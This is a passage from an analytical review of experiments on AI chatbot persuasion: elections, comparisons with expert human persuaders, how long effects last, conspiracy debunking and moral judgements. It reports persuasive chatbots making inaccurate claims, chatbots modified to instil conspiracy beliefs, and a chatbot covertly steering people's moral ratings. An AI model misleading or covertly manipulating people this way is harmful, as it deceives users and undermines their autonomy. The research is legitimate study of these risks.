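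After one month, the opinion shift among people who had only read a text had halved, from 6.1 points to 3.0. This left them almost level with people who had discussed the same ten issues with a chatbot, so most of the conversation's immediate advantage had gone. The one-month estimates are imprecise (for the text, anything from 1.5 to 4.5 points is plausible), so conversation may still have had a lead of about a point. The researchers suggest that campaigns might routinely replace written messages with conversations because conversations are so much more persuasive. But their follow-up gives a campaign little reason to do this if it wants people to still hold the opinion a month later.

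One possible explanation is that a conversation adds short-lived influences, such as momentum or a wish not to contradict a polite partner, while the main arguments have a lasting effect however people encounter them. The experiment was not designed to test this.

The researchers also did the follow-up before testing the most persuasive chatbots. If 40% of the 15.9-point effect remained after a month, that would be more than 6 points, but nobody has measured this, and the effect might fade faster if it depended on more doubtful claims. A later study comparing AI with expert human persuaders followed its participants for ten months.

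### Candidates in real elections

Opinions about candidates are usually firmer than opinions about policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans to place themselves on a scale from 0 (for Kamala Harris) to 100 (for Donald Trump). Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates. The researchers instructed the chatbots to stay polite and factual and to fit their arguments to the person's stated political preferences.

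People who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked to the pro-Harris one. The experiment had no neutral conversation for comparison, so this figure combines the effects of both chatbots. If both were equally effective, each moved people by about 1.4 points. The British effects were measured against a control group, so the gap between the two countries is larger than the difference between 2.9 points in America and 9.4 in Britain.

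Reports differ on how far the chatbots moved voters who supported the opposing candidate. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Science News reports that Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris and Harris voters almost 4 points towards Trump.

The study's supplement supports Bailey and Torres. In its main analysis, the gap between the two chatbots was 3.7 points for people who began one standard deviation to the Trump side of the average, and 2.1 points for those equally far to the Harris side. Committed supporters had little room to move further towards their own candidate, so most of each gap probably came from the chatbot supporting the other candidate. That would mean Trump voters moved more towards Harris than Harris voters did towards Trump, although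 the difference between the two sides was only just statistically significant.

Bailey and Torres add that 3.9 points is about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. This overstates the chatbots' advantage, because it compares the group that moved most with an average for advertisements. The 1.4 points per chatbot is a fairer figure to use. Vargiu and Nai estimate that advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, so the chatbots probably still have a larger effect, but by a smaller margin.

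The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland, where people who talked to opposing chatbots ended up about 10 points apart. In Canada, 1,530 people talked to a chatbot supporting either Mark Carney, the Liberal candidate for prime minister, or his Conservative rival, Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, 2,118 people talked to one supporting either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in the 2025 presidential election. Lin and his co-authors also ran a smaller experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without an extreme view, hearing the case for legalisation rather than the case against it made a difference of 22.7 points. Even strong opponents finished 14.8 points more favourable than a control group after a chatbot argued for legalisation, though with only 99 people the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 24.

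A plausible explanation for this range is that chatbots persuade more when they can give people new information. By the autumn of 2024, a chatbot could tell most Americans little that was new about Trump, while few people in Massachusetts had studied the regulation of psychedelics. But the experiments also differed in dates, samples and conversation topics, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

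In Poland, Lin and colleagues also tested chatbots that did not tailor their arguments to the individual. The gap between the two sides was 1.6 points smaller than with tailoring, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result agrees with the British finding on personalisation, but it is too imprecise on its own to rule out that tailoring adds several points.

Rand told AFP that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, switched their stated vote, according to The Star. Those fractions are close to the differences in voting intention between people who talked to opposing chatbots. In Canada, for example, people who had talked to the pro-Poilievre chatbot were 9.8 percentage points more likely to choose Poilievre than people who had talked to the pro-Carney one. The before-and-after changes produced by a single chatbot were smaller,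 at 7.2 points for Poilievre and 5.0 for Carney. Rand also pointed out that saying how you intend to vote is different from actually voting that way.

Here too, most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but some were not, even though the chatbots were instructed to be factual. Vargiu and Nai report that in all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. They suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models have learned. A campaign could therefore mislead more voters than its opponent even if it used such a chatbot honestly.

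About a third of the American effect remained after a month, or about 1 point of the initial 2.9, which is half a point for each chatbot. Vargiu and Nai take this as an answer to critics who expected the shifts to be too volatile to matter, but it is better evidence that some effect lasts than that a large one does.

### Whether people would listen at home

The main objection to all these experiments is that researchers paid people for their attention. At home, someone who dislikes a candidate can close the window as soon as a chatbot starts to praise him, or never open it. Vargiu and Nai raise this objection and add that real campaigns expose voters to competing messages. Hackenburg and colleagues call the reliance on paid attention perhaps the most important limit on their own findings. They also excluded anyone who failed a short writing test at the start, so their participants were probably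 more willing than most people to read and answer political arguments.

Participants in Britain received the same pay whether they stopped the conversation after two turns or continued to ten, and on average they continued to seven. People who have started such a conversation therefore don't seem to need extra pay to continue it. But these participants had already agreed to take part in a study, and the experiments didn't measure how many people would have begun the conversation for free.

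The British results also weaken the related objection that participants changed their answers only to please the researchers. People who talked to the smallest Qwen models had just as much reason to do so in the same kind of study, yet their answers moved by less than 2 points. These models may have argued so badly that some users could not tell which side they were on, and so did not know which answer would please the researchers. But the effect of the better chatbots also varied with their instructions, and participants had no obvious reason to want to please the researchers more after hearing facts than after hearing an appeal to moral values. Politeness also does not easily explain the effects that remained a month later.

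Weighting the British sample to match the census for age, sex and education barely changed the results. The weighting corrects for differences between Prolific users and the population in those respects, but not for their willingness to take part. Earlier research has found that messages that work better in paid online samples also tend to work better in nationally representative ones. The ranking of the features, with information well ahead of personalisation, is therefore likely to hold up better outside the experiments than the 9.4-point effect.

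According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may not carry over to real politics. The effects there could be larger or smaller. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who learned of the chatbot's instructions in advance shifted about half as far as those who didn't, so a chatbot that hid its purpose might be more persuasive than those in the election experiments. But voters who know the purpose of a campaign's chatbot can avoid it, whereas the participants had agreed to talk to theirs.

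How much such chatbots could sway an electorate therefore depends heavily on how many people would start a conversation with one and stay in it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to offer the chatbot to a random part of the public without paying them to use it, then compare everyone who received the offer, including those who ignored it, with people who did not receive it. Neither study did this. Hackenburg and colleagues cite preliminary work suggesting that the long, evidence-filled conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to get people to have outside a study.

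## AI against expert human persuaders, and what was left ten months later

Most of the experiments on political chatbots compared persuasion by AI with no persuasion, so they don't show whether a skilled person could have done just as well. If one could, AI would mainly make persuasion cheaper.

Two comparisons with older models did not settle whether AI is more persuasive than expert humans. In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), GPT-4 debated ordinary people. When it had some personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64.4% of the debates where one side was more persuasive than the other. *This House Debates AI* set a large Llama model against 20 experienced debaters in 100 formal debates, and the model won 51.2% of them. But independent raters decided who had won, and a rater can think one side argued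 better without changing their own opinion.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited expert opponents and also measured changes in opinion. They first posted their study in June 2026 as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, then revised it as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across its four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 typed conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. Hackenburg and some of his co-authors also ran the large British experiments of the year before, so the two studies are not independent.

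### Five groups of human persuaders

Three of the experiments measured attitudes before and after a conversation about one of ten British policy positions, including keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and returning objects such as the Parthenon Marbles. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

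Six models did the persuading, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All of them had the instruction to concentrate on information, which had worked best in the earlier British experiments. Their human rivals came from five groups:

- **Random laypeople** were a representative sample of British Prolific workers, with a £10 bonus for the best tenth.
- **Tournament winners** were the top performers among 1,154 Prolific workers who had competed over three weeks and four elimination rounds.
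- **Elite debaters** had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions by vote and did about eight hours of paid research.
- **Coached debaters** were 43 of the same debaters, who returned after two four-hour training sessions.
- **Professional canvassers** came from a British fundraising firm. Their median experience was about 10,000 conversations, and they earned £140 an hour.

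The last four groups also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved people, in percentage points.

| Persuaders | Number | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
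| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had about twice the effect of random laypeople, so skill and preparation matter. AI was still more persuasive than every human group, and it led on each of the ten issues. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, 3.7 at the 75th).

An average could hide a few people who were better than the AI, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The best was a coached debater at 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. The method pulls each estimate towards the group's average, because a person with only ten or twenty conversations may have been lucky, but this also tends to hide exceptional people. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If everyone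 were as good as the AI, chance alone would produce about 16, so there is little sign that any of them was better than the AI.

During training, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their past conversations, see how far each had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (the plausible range is −0.5 to 2.5).

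### Slowing the AI down

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, the researchers added a version of the AI that had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed.

The speed was easy to control with a delay, but the models kept missing their word limits, so the researchers adjusted the limit every day to bring the overall average to the desired length. If they wanted an average of 50 words and the first half of the conversations had averaged 60, they would tell the model to write 40 for the rest.

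The slowed AI had no advantage over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (plausible range −1.7 to 1.6). In the same experiment, the unrestricted AI moved people 4.2 points further than the slowed one.

The researchers again attribute the result to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The restriction cut that number from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Their scores for argument strength and for how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while scores for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by about half as much. The slowed AI also seemed more human, but this evidently did not make up for the lost information. Across all the groups of people and versions of AI in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once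 the researchers adjusted for it, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

This is better evidence than the correlation in the earlier British experiments, because here the researchers randomly assigned a limit on how much the AI could write. But a shorter message has less room to answer an objection or explain why a fact matters, as well as fewer claims, and the test can't separate these effects.

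The number of claims seems to be only part of the explanation. If 1.6 extra claims were an increase of 54%, coaching took the debaters from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5, yet they then tied with an AI that made 12. Either they got more out of each claim, or they had some other strength that the AI lacked. Such an advantage would be easy to miss in the main comparison, where the AI made so many more claims.

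The AI's advantage should be smaller where people can deliver material faster. Typing 54 words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, far slower than ordinary speech. The chat software also slowed people down by preventing them from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply. This was a reasonable way to keep human persuaders from using AI-written answers, but the researchers acknowledge that people who can paste prepared material might do better. A campaign worker with a file of good answers, for example, would have some of the AI's speed. Nobody has yet run the same contest in speech, where a person could get through much more material.

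On average, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders did, and others made much less accurate ones.

### Asking for money

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked about the charity Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

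People who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of their £1 bonus than people who had talked to a canvasser, or about 15 pence more each. The June version of the study reported a difference of 10.8 points. Both versions report the same dates and number of participants, so the revision presumably comes from the analysis and not from new data.

The June version also contained the widely repeated claim that AI was nearly three times as effective as professionals. That ratio came from an AI effect of 17.2 points and a canvasser effect of 6.4, both measured against a control group. The plausible range for the canvasser effect ran from zero to 12.8, so the true ratio could be well under two or much more than three. The difference in pence is safer to rely on than the ratio.

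Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, objects that fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. Giving away part of an unexpected bonus is easier than setting up a monthly payment from one's own account. The canvassers also normally meet people in person, and a typed chat removes whatever they achieve through voice, appearance and timing. Their result measures how well they persuade by typing, and they might do much better in their ordinary work.

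Linch guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between a typical person's and a typical professional's. He gives more weight to the apparent lack of large effects outside the laboratory than to the experiments, and he counts building relationships and directing public attention as persuasion. The experiments don't contradict his guess, because they tested a much narrower skill, which was changing a stranger's answer in a conversation of about 15 minutes.

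Human campaigners also have trouble getting people into such conversations, and this limits how much a campaign would gain from switching to AI. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, regards attention as the main bottleneck. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods. That is a saving, but a much smaller one than the price of a chatbot's time alone would suggest.

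### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. The median gap since the conversation was 10 months for the first two experiments and 5 months for the third. The 2,782 people from these experiments who took part again answered the three attitude questions on each issue they had discussed.

| | Immediately | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
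| Effect of human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp |

After ten months, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained, and almost none of the human persuaders' effect. The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The remaining human effect, 0.4 points, is too close to zero to compare the two reliably as a ratio, so these results don't show that opinions changed by AI last several times longer.

The human persuaders' effect had nearly disappeared, which is surprising because field experiments have found that canvassers can change political attitudes durably. Those canvassers had long conversations in person, and many used techniques that depend on getting people to talk about their own experiences. A typed exchange about the Parthenon Marbles may be easier to forget than a conversation like that.

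About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, its participants received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. The researchers could not detect any effect of the earlier conversation on how much participants gave. This would matter to anyone hoping that one good conversation creates a regular donor, though it may not matter much to a fundraiser who already has the first donation.

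About 69% of the 4,055 participants in the three attitude experiments returned for the follow-up, and the missing 31% are a reason for caution. If they had kept none of the AI's effect, the average across everyone would be about 1.3 points instead of 1.9 (0.69 × 1.9). The conclusion that most of the effect had gone still holds unless they kept their new opinions far better than the people who returned. The researchers also had not preregistered the follow-up, so they had more freedom in how to analyse it than with the original results, though they used the same statistical models.

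Dropout was much lower during the original experiments, when between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants left after meeting their partner. In the first two, fewer people dropped out of conversations with AI than with human persuaders. The researchers checked whether this could explain AI's lead by removing the most favourable answers from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups had lost the same share. AI was still ahead after this deliberately harsh correction.

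A lasting effect is also some evidence that participants weren't only being polite to the researchers. When they filled in a new survey ten months later, no persuader was present, and they probably remembered the conversation only vaguely. Politeness should have worn off by then, so any remaining effect is more likely to be a real change of opinion.

This argument applies only to the part of the change that remained. The other 11 points may have been real changes of opinion that faded, or partly politeness, and the follow-up can't separate the two. People who remember their earlier answers may also repeat them to be consistent, which would make a polite answer last longer. The comparison between AI and human persuaders addresses the politeness objection more directly. Participants in both groups had a partner who openly argued for one side, and they had about the same reason to be polite,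 yet those who talked to the AI changed their opinions much more.

### What a constant rate of decay would leave

In the earlier British experiments, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after one month. A simple way to extrapolate is to assume that the effect shrinks by the same proportion each month. If a share *r* remains after one month, then *r*² remains after two and *r*¹⁰ after ten.

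With *r* at 0.42, about 0.02% of the effect (0.42¹⁰) would remain after ten months. An effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to 0.002 points, too small for any survey to detect.

The observed share was between 14% and 15%, several hundred times as much. The fact that some participants had waited only five months does not explain the difference. Even if everyone had waited only five months, retaining 42% of the effect each month would leave 1.3% of it, or less than 0.2 points.

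One reading is that the decay slows down. Suppose 15% of the original effect is permanent and the other 85% fades at a constant monthly rate, leaving 40% of the total after one month. The temporary part would then have fallen from 85% to 25% of the original effect, so about 29% of it survives each month. The total would be 22% after two months and 17% after three, and would hardly change after that. A follow-up at one month would measure the effect while it was still fading quickly, and one at ten months would measure only the permanent part.

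The averages could also reflect differences in how much of the change each person kept. If one person in seven kept their new opinion in full and everyone else went back to their old one, the average would be the same as if everyone had kept a seventh of the change. Each person's ratings on several dates could help distinguish these cases, though ratings also drift for other reasons.

However, no one measured one-month retention in the newer study, and the two studies differ in ways that might affect it. The one-month figures come from people who had talked to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Participants in the newer study talked to several newer models, mostly about other issues, and had longer conversations. If those conversations were more memorable, the decay may not have slowed. If people kept about 83% of the effect each month, roughly 15% would also be left after ten months. Asking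 the same people again after one, three and ten months would show whether the decay slows.

The answer matters for a campaign's timing. With slowing decay, a conversation in the week before an election would keep most of its effect on polling day, while one three months earlier would keep little more than its permanent part. With a steady 83%, the earlier conversation would still have more than half of its effect. If each conversation leaves a permanent effect, several might also add up over a year, but all the decay figures come from people who discussed an issue at most a few times. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

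## Shifts reported not to fade: conspiracy beliefs, moral judgements and intellectual humility

Most of a persuasive conversation's effect on political views wears off within months, but a few experiments on other topics have reported shifts that hardly faded. The best-known experiment concerns conspiracy theories, which psychologists had long thought especially hard to argue people out of. On one popular account, people believe these theories because doing so meets a psychological need, such as control or certainty, so evidence should make little difference.

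Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to reduce these beliefs had failed because the rebuttals were too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people who believe the same one may rely on quite different evidence, so a general rebuttal may never mention the evidence that convinced a particular person.

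### Answering a believer's own evidence

Participants described in their own words a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest GPT model at the time, condensed each description into a short statement. Participants rated that statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and those who rated it below 50 did not continue.

The treatment group then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers gave the model each person's reasons and rating at the start and instructed it to persuade that person that the theory was wrong. The control group talked to an AI about an unrelated topic. The researchers told everyone they were talking to an AI.

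In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Afterwards, 27.4% of the treated participants rated their theory below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the second, larger experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. In both experiments, treated participants' belief fell by about a fifth. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points (plausible range 0.3 to 11.4), among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

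The researchers followed up only the first experiment, after 10 days and after two months. At two months, average belief differed by 0.03 points from its level right after the conversation, with a plausible range of −2.2 to 2.3. Even at the unfavourable end of that range, more than 85% of the effect would have remained. About 14% of participants did not return, but if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

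In 2026, *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* about the paper. It reported that the screening rules described in the paper differed from those in the analysis code, and that an error in merging files had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 the researchers posted a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The number of people in the main analyses dropped from 2,190 to 2,044, but the fall in belief is still about 20% and still lasts two months. The more detailed figures given here come from the original version, so some may be slightly off.

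Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who was not on the team, says he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. That report doesn't mention a follow-up in either experiment, so it is better evidence that belief falls immediately than that the fall lasts.

### Why the conversations work

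In a magazine article published in Slovenian, *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand argue that many people who believe conspiracy theories are fairly reasonable but misinformed. For example, people who doubt the official account of the September 11 attacks often point out that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot agrees, then gives an answer that few people would have ready in an argument with a relative. It cites the American Institute of Steel Construction, which says the fuel burns hot enough to take away more than half of the steel's strength, enough to bring down a tower.

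A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's checked claims as true and the rest as misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

Later experiments tested whether something other than the evidence was responsible for the effect. *Just the facts*, a working paper from the same research group, varied features of the conversation across eight treatment groups, with 1,297 participants in total. The effect still appeared under most of these changes, so it does not seem to depend on a particular detail of the original set-up.

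In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 people, the conversations worked even on participants who thought the chatbot was a person. This suggests that people don't give way only because they see a machine as neutral. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* goes further and concludes that chatbots work despite people's awareness that they are machines. That conclusion fits an earlier finding by Costello and colleagues that people who trusted AI less changed their minds less.

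Researchers have since used similar conversations to reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*) and in false claims about elections (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, *Dialogues on Democracy*). New theories are a harder test because nobody has written a rebuttal yet. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments on such theories, one run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other shortly after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 1,514 participants, who all held conspiratorial beliefs about one of these events, talked to the chatbot about their theory, read a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information, or talked to an AI about cats and dogs. The chatbot could counter these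 theories too, although it often had to say that there was not yet enough information to draw a conclusion.

Chatbots can also raise belief in conspiracy theories. Welingelichte Kringen's *ChatGPT heeft verrassend veel invloed op je overtuigingen*, a Dutch news digest, reports that existing chatbots convinced people of such theories after researchers modified them to do so. The digest doesn't name the study or give the size or duration of the effect, so it is weak evidence. But the result would not be surprising, since the political chatbots that persuaded people most also made many inaccurate claims. If the report is right, chatbots can change people's minds with false evidence, at least temporarily.

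The digest also describes chatbots that mostly asked people why they believed a theory and what might change their minds. People with doubts became less certain, while committed believers barely changed. The chatbot that supplied counterevidence did shift the views of committed believers, which again suggests that evidence matters, although these were separate experiments with different participants.

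### Moral judgements two weeks later

Three 2026 preprints report lasting shifts on questions that evidence seems less likely to settle. For the smallest study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral).

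After each rating, participants talked for five minutes with a chatbot built on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. For four of the wrongs, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it talked about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred dogs or cats. Participants gave a new rating right after each conversation, and 47 of them rated the wrongs once more after 14 to 16 days.

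Teng and colleagues summarise the results in a persuasion index, which is how far a person's rating moved towards the chatbot's position, divided by their first rating. Someone whose rating falls from 8 to 7 after an argument for leniency scores 1 ÷ 8, or 0.125. The average was 0.087 immediately after the conversation and 0.158 two weeks later, and the researchers conclude that the effect grew stronger over time.

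The growth is doubtful because the index for the undiscussed wrongs also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030. The difference between the two conditions therefore grew only from 0.107 to 0.128, and the ratings themselves did not change significantly between the second and third dates.

A bigger problem is that the chatbot almost always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way on their own, through regression to the mean. Someone who gives an 8 partly on a whim will probably give a lower number next time. For the discussed wrongs, a fall from a high rating and a rise from a low one both count as success. The index for the undiscussed wrongs doesn't correct for regression to the mean, because it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so they cancel out.

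In a supplementary analysis, the researchers dealt with this by splitting the undiscussed wrongs into those with high and low first ratings. Neither group's ratings had changed significantly a few minutes later, so the immediate effect looks real. After two weeks, the high ratings of undiscussed wrongs had fallen, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence of persistence. But the gap between discussed and undiscussed wrongs had therefore narrowed, as it would if the chatbot's effect were fading.

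Participants also rated how severely each wrongdoer should be punished. Those ratings moved in the chatbot's direction at first, but after two weeks they no longer differed detectably from the control condition overall.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned as a deontologist, who believes some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other as a utilitarian, who believes the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed all of them with one of the two models a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The analysis included 124 of the 160 people who began.

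In half of the dilemmas, harming someone would do more good than harm, so the utilitarian and deontological principles conflict. In the rest, the harm would achieve too little to justify it, so it is wrong under both principles. People who reject harm in both kinds of dilemma get a high deontological score, and people who accept it only when the benefits are large get a high utilitarian score. These scores measure the two tendencies separately, and each model raised the score for its own principle.

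Lyu and colleagues describe the later decline as slight. Their first experiment had no untreated group, but the people who talked to the opposite model can serve as a comparison. Adjusted for the first wave, the gap between the two groups in deontological scores was 0.88 right after the conversations and 0.50 two weeks later, or about 57% of its original size. The gap in utilitarian scores fell from 1.00 to 0.83, so 83% remained. These figures are calculated from the published averages, and with about 60 people per group, neither percentage is precise.

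A second experiment, with 274 Americans and no follow-up, tested whether the shift extended to questions the models had not discussed. People who had talked to the deontological model scored higher on deontology than a control group, and those with higher scores were less willing to vote for new policies on subjects such as compulsory vaccination and organ donation. The researchers conclude that the model changed policy views by changing moral principles. Their analysis is consistent with this, but they randomly assigned only the models, not the scores, so something else about the conversations could have affected both the scores and the policy views.

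### Learning to doubt oneself

Intellectual humility is the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and need revising. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tried to raise it in an experiment with 400 people. The assistant explained the idea, helped participants apply it to particular situations, and asked them for examples from their own lives, questioning their reasoning along the way. It did not argue for a position on any issue. A control group had an unrelated conversation of the same length.

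Participants rated their own humility on a six-item questionnaire with a 7-point scale. The treatment group's score rose 0.19 points more than the control group's, equivalent to about 3 points on a 0–100 scale. Two weeks later, among the 346 people who answered again, the difference was still 0.19. The effect was 0.46 standard deviations at first and 0.41 at the follow-up.

Mahjabin and Baten found no detectable decay, but their estimate is so imprecise that a loss of 0.09 points, or about half of the effect, remains plausible. A more basic doubt is that the higher questionnaire scores may partly show that people had learned which answers sound humble. They had just spent a conversation learning why it is good to admit one's limits, and the control group had no such lesson.

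### Did these shifts really last longer?

None of the three preprints shows that moral judgements or humility hold up better than political attitudes. How much of an effect remains depends on the length of the follow-up. In the British political experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. An effect that faded steadily at that rate would still be at 60% to 65% of its original size after half a month. The moral dilemma study is consistent with this, as 57% of one gap and 83% of the other remained after two weeks. The humility study cannot rule out the same rate of fading, because a loss of up to half could have gone undetected. The Hong Kong study had only 47 people at the follow-up, so it provides little evidence of whether its effect faded faster or slower.

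A short follow-up or a small sample can't explain why the conspiracy effect lasted. If only 40% of the effect had carried over each month, 16% would have remained after two months, or 2.7 of the original 16.8 points. Costello and colleagues found almost all of it remaining, and their estimate is precise enough to rule out such a large loss. The length of the conversations can't explain the difference either, because it was about the same as in the British experiments.

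Repeated questioning could make a shift look more durable than it is if people stick to their earlier answers, and participants in all four studies answered the same questions at least three times. But the British researchers also repeated their questions, and the effects they measured still faded, so repetition could explain the difference only if it affects conspiracy beliefs more. That is possible, because a single statement summarising one's own theory is probably easier to remember than three questions about an assigned policy, and participants had an extra reminder when they rated it after 10 days. Researchers could test this by skipping the rating straight after the conversation for a random half of the participants and asking them only two months later.

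Selective publication is harder to judge. Lasting effects are more newsworthy than ones that disappear, and smaller studies are more likely to produce striking results by chance. This is a particular concern for the study with 53 participants. Lyu and colleagues preregistered both of their experiments, which limits the freedom to pick a flattering analysis but doesn't reveal other researchers' unsuccessful studies. For conspiracy beliefs, so many experiments have found an immediate effect that selective publication is unlikely to explain it. The two-month result has much less support, since only one of the two original experiments had a follow-up.

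Two explanations specific to conspiracy theories remain. One, which Costello and colleagues stress, is that the chatbot answered each person's own evidence. This may well explain why belief fell where general rebuttals had failed, but it is less convincing as a reason why the fall lasted. The political chatbots also responded to whatever the user wrote. Some were given the user's reasons in advance, but this added less than a point to their effect. A better test would compare the people who discussed an assassination theory with those who read the fact sheet, months after both groups had changed their minds.

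The other explanation is that conspiracy theories depend on factual claims in a way that political attitudes usually don't. If someone believes that explosives brought down the Twin Towers because jet fuel can't melt steel, learning that steel weakens long before it melts removes the reason for the belief, and that reason is still gone two months later. By contrast, 20 facts in favour of a higher pension age can be true and matter to someone without removing the reasons against it, which they will go on hearing from their party, the news and their friends.

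This seems the most plausible explanation, though the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody randomly assigned people to hold a factual belief or a political attitude, and the two sets of experiments differ in other ways. The conspiracy believers chose their own subject and all started on the same side, while the political participants received an issue at random. Almost everything the debunking chatbot said was true, so anyone who checked its claims later would usually have found them confirmed, whereas the most persuasive political chatbots were much less accurate.

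Two comparisons could help to separate these possibilities. The first is between political and less political conspiracy theories. Belief in theories about heated political subjects, such as fraud in the 2020 US presidential election, fell by 10.6 points at first. If it later rose again while belief in less political theories stayed down, news and party loyalty would be a likely reason why political persuasion fades. The data are public, but the groups would be small, because only 748 people took part in the experiment with the follow-up and their theories covered about a dozen subjects. The second comparison is between people whom a chatbot has talked out of a conspiracy theory and people whom it has talked into one. If the new belief lasted as long as a correction does, the accuracy of the chatbot's claims could not be the reason that corrections last.

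## Ordinary assistants, and what the experiments imply for everyday use

In the experiments on political chatbots and conspiracy theories, the researchers told the chatbot which way to change people's views. Most people who ask an assistant about a tax or a voting rule use one without such instructions. It can still influence them, because any answer emphasizes some facts and arguments over others. Even a small influence could matter when more than a billion people use a single product.

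### Talking a policy over with an unmodified assistant

For *DeliberationBench*, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six widely used models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants first rated, from 0 to 10, several proposals on one of twelve topics, such as tax reform or alternative energy. Three-quarters then discussed that topic with the model, while the rest talked to it about travel.

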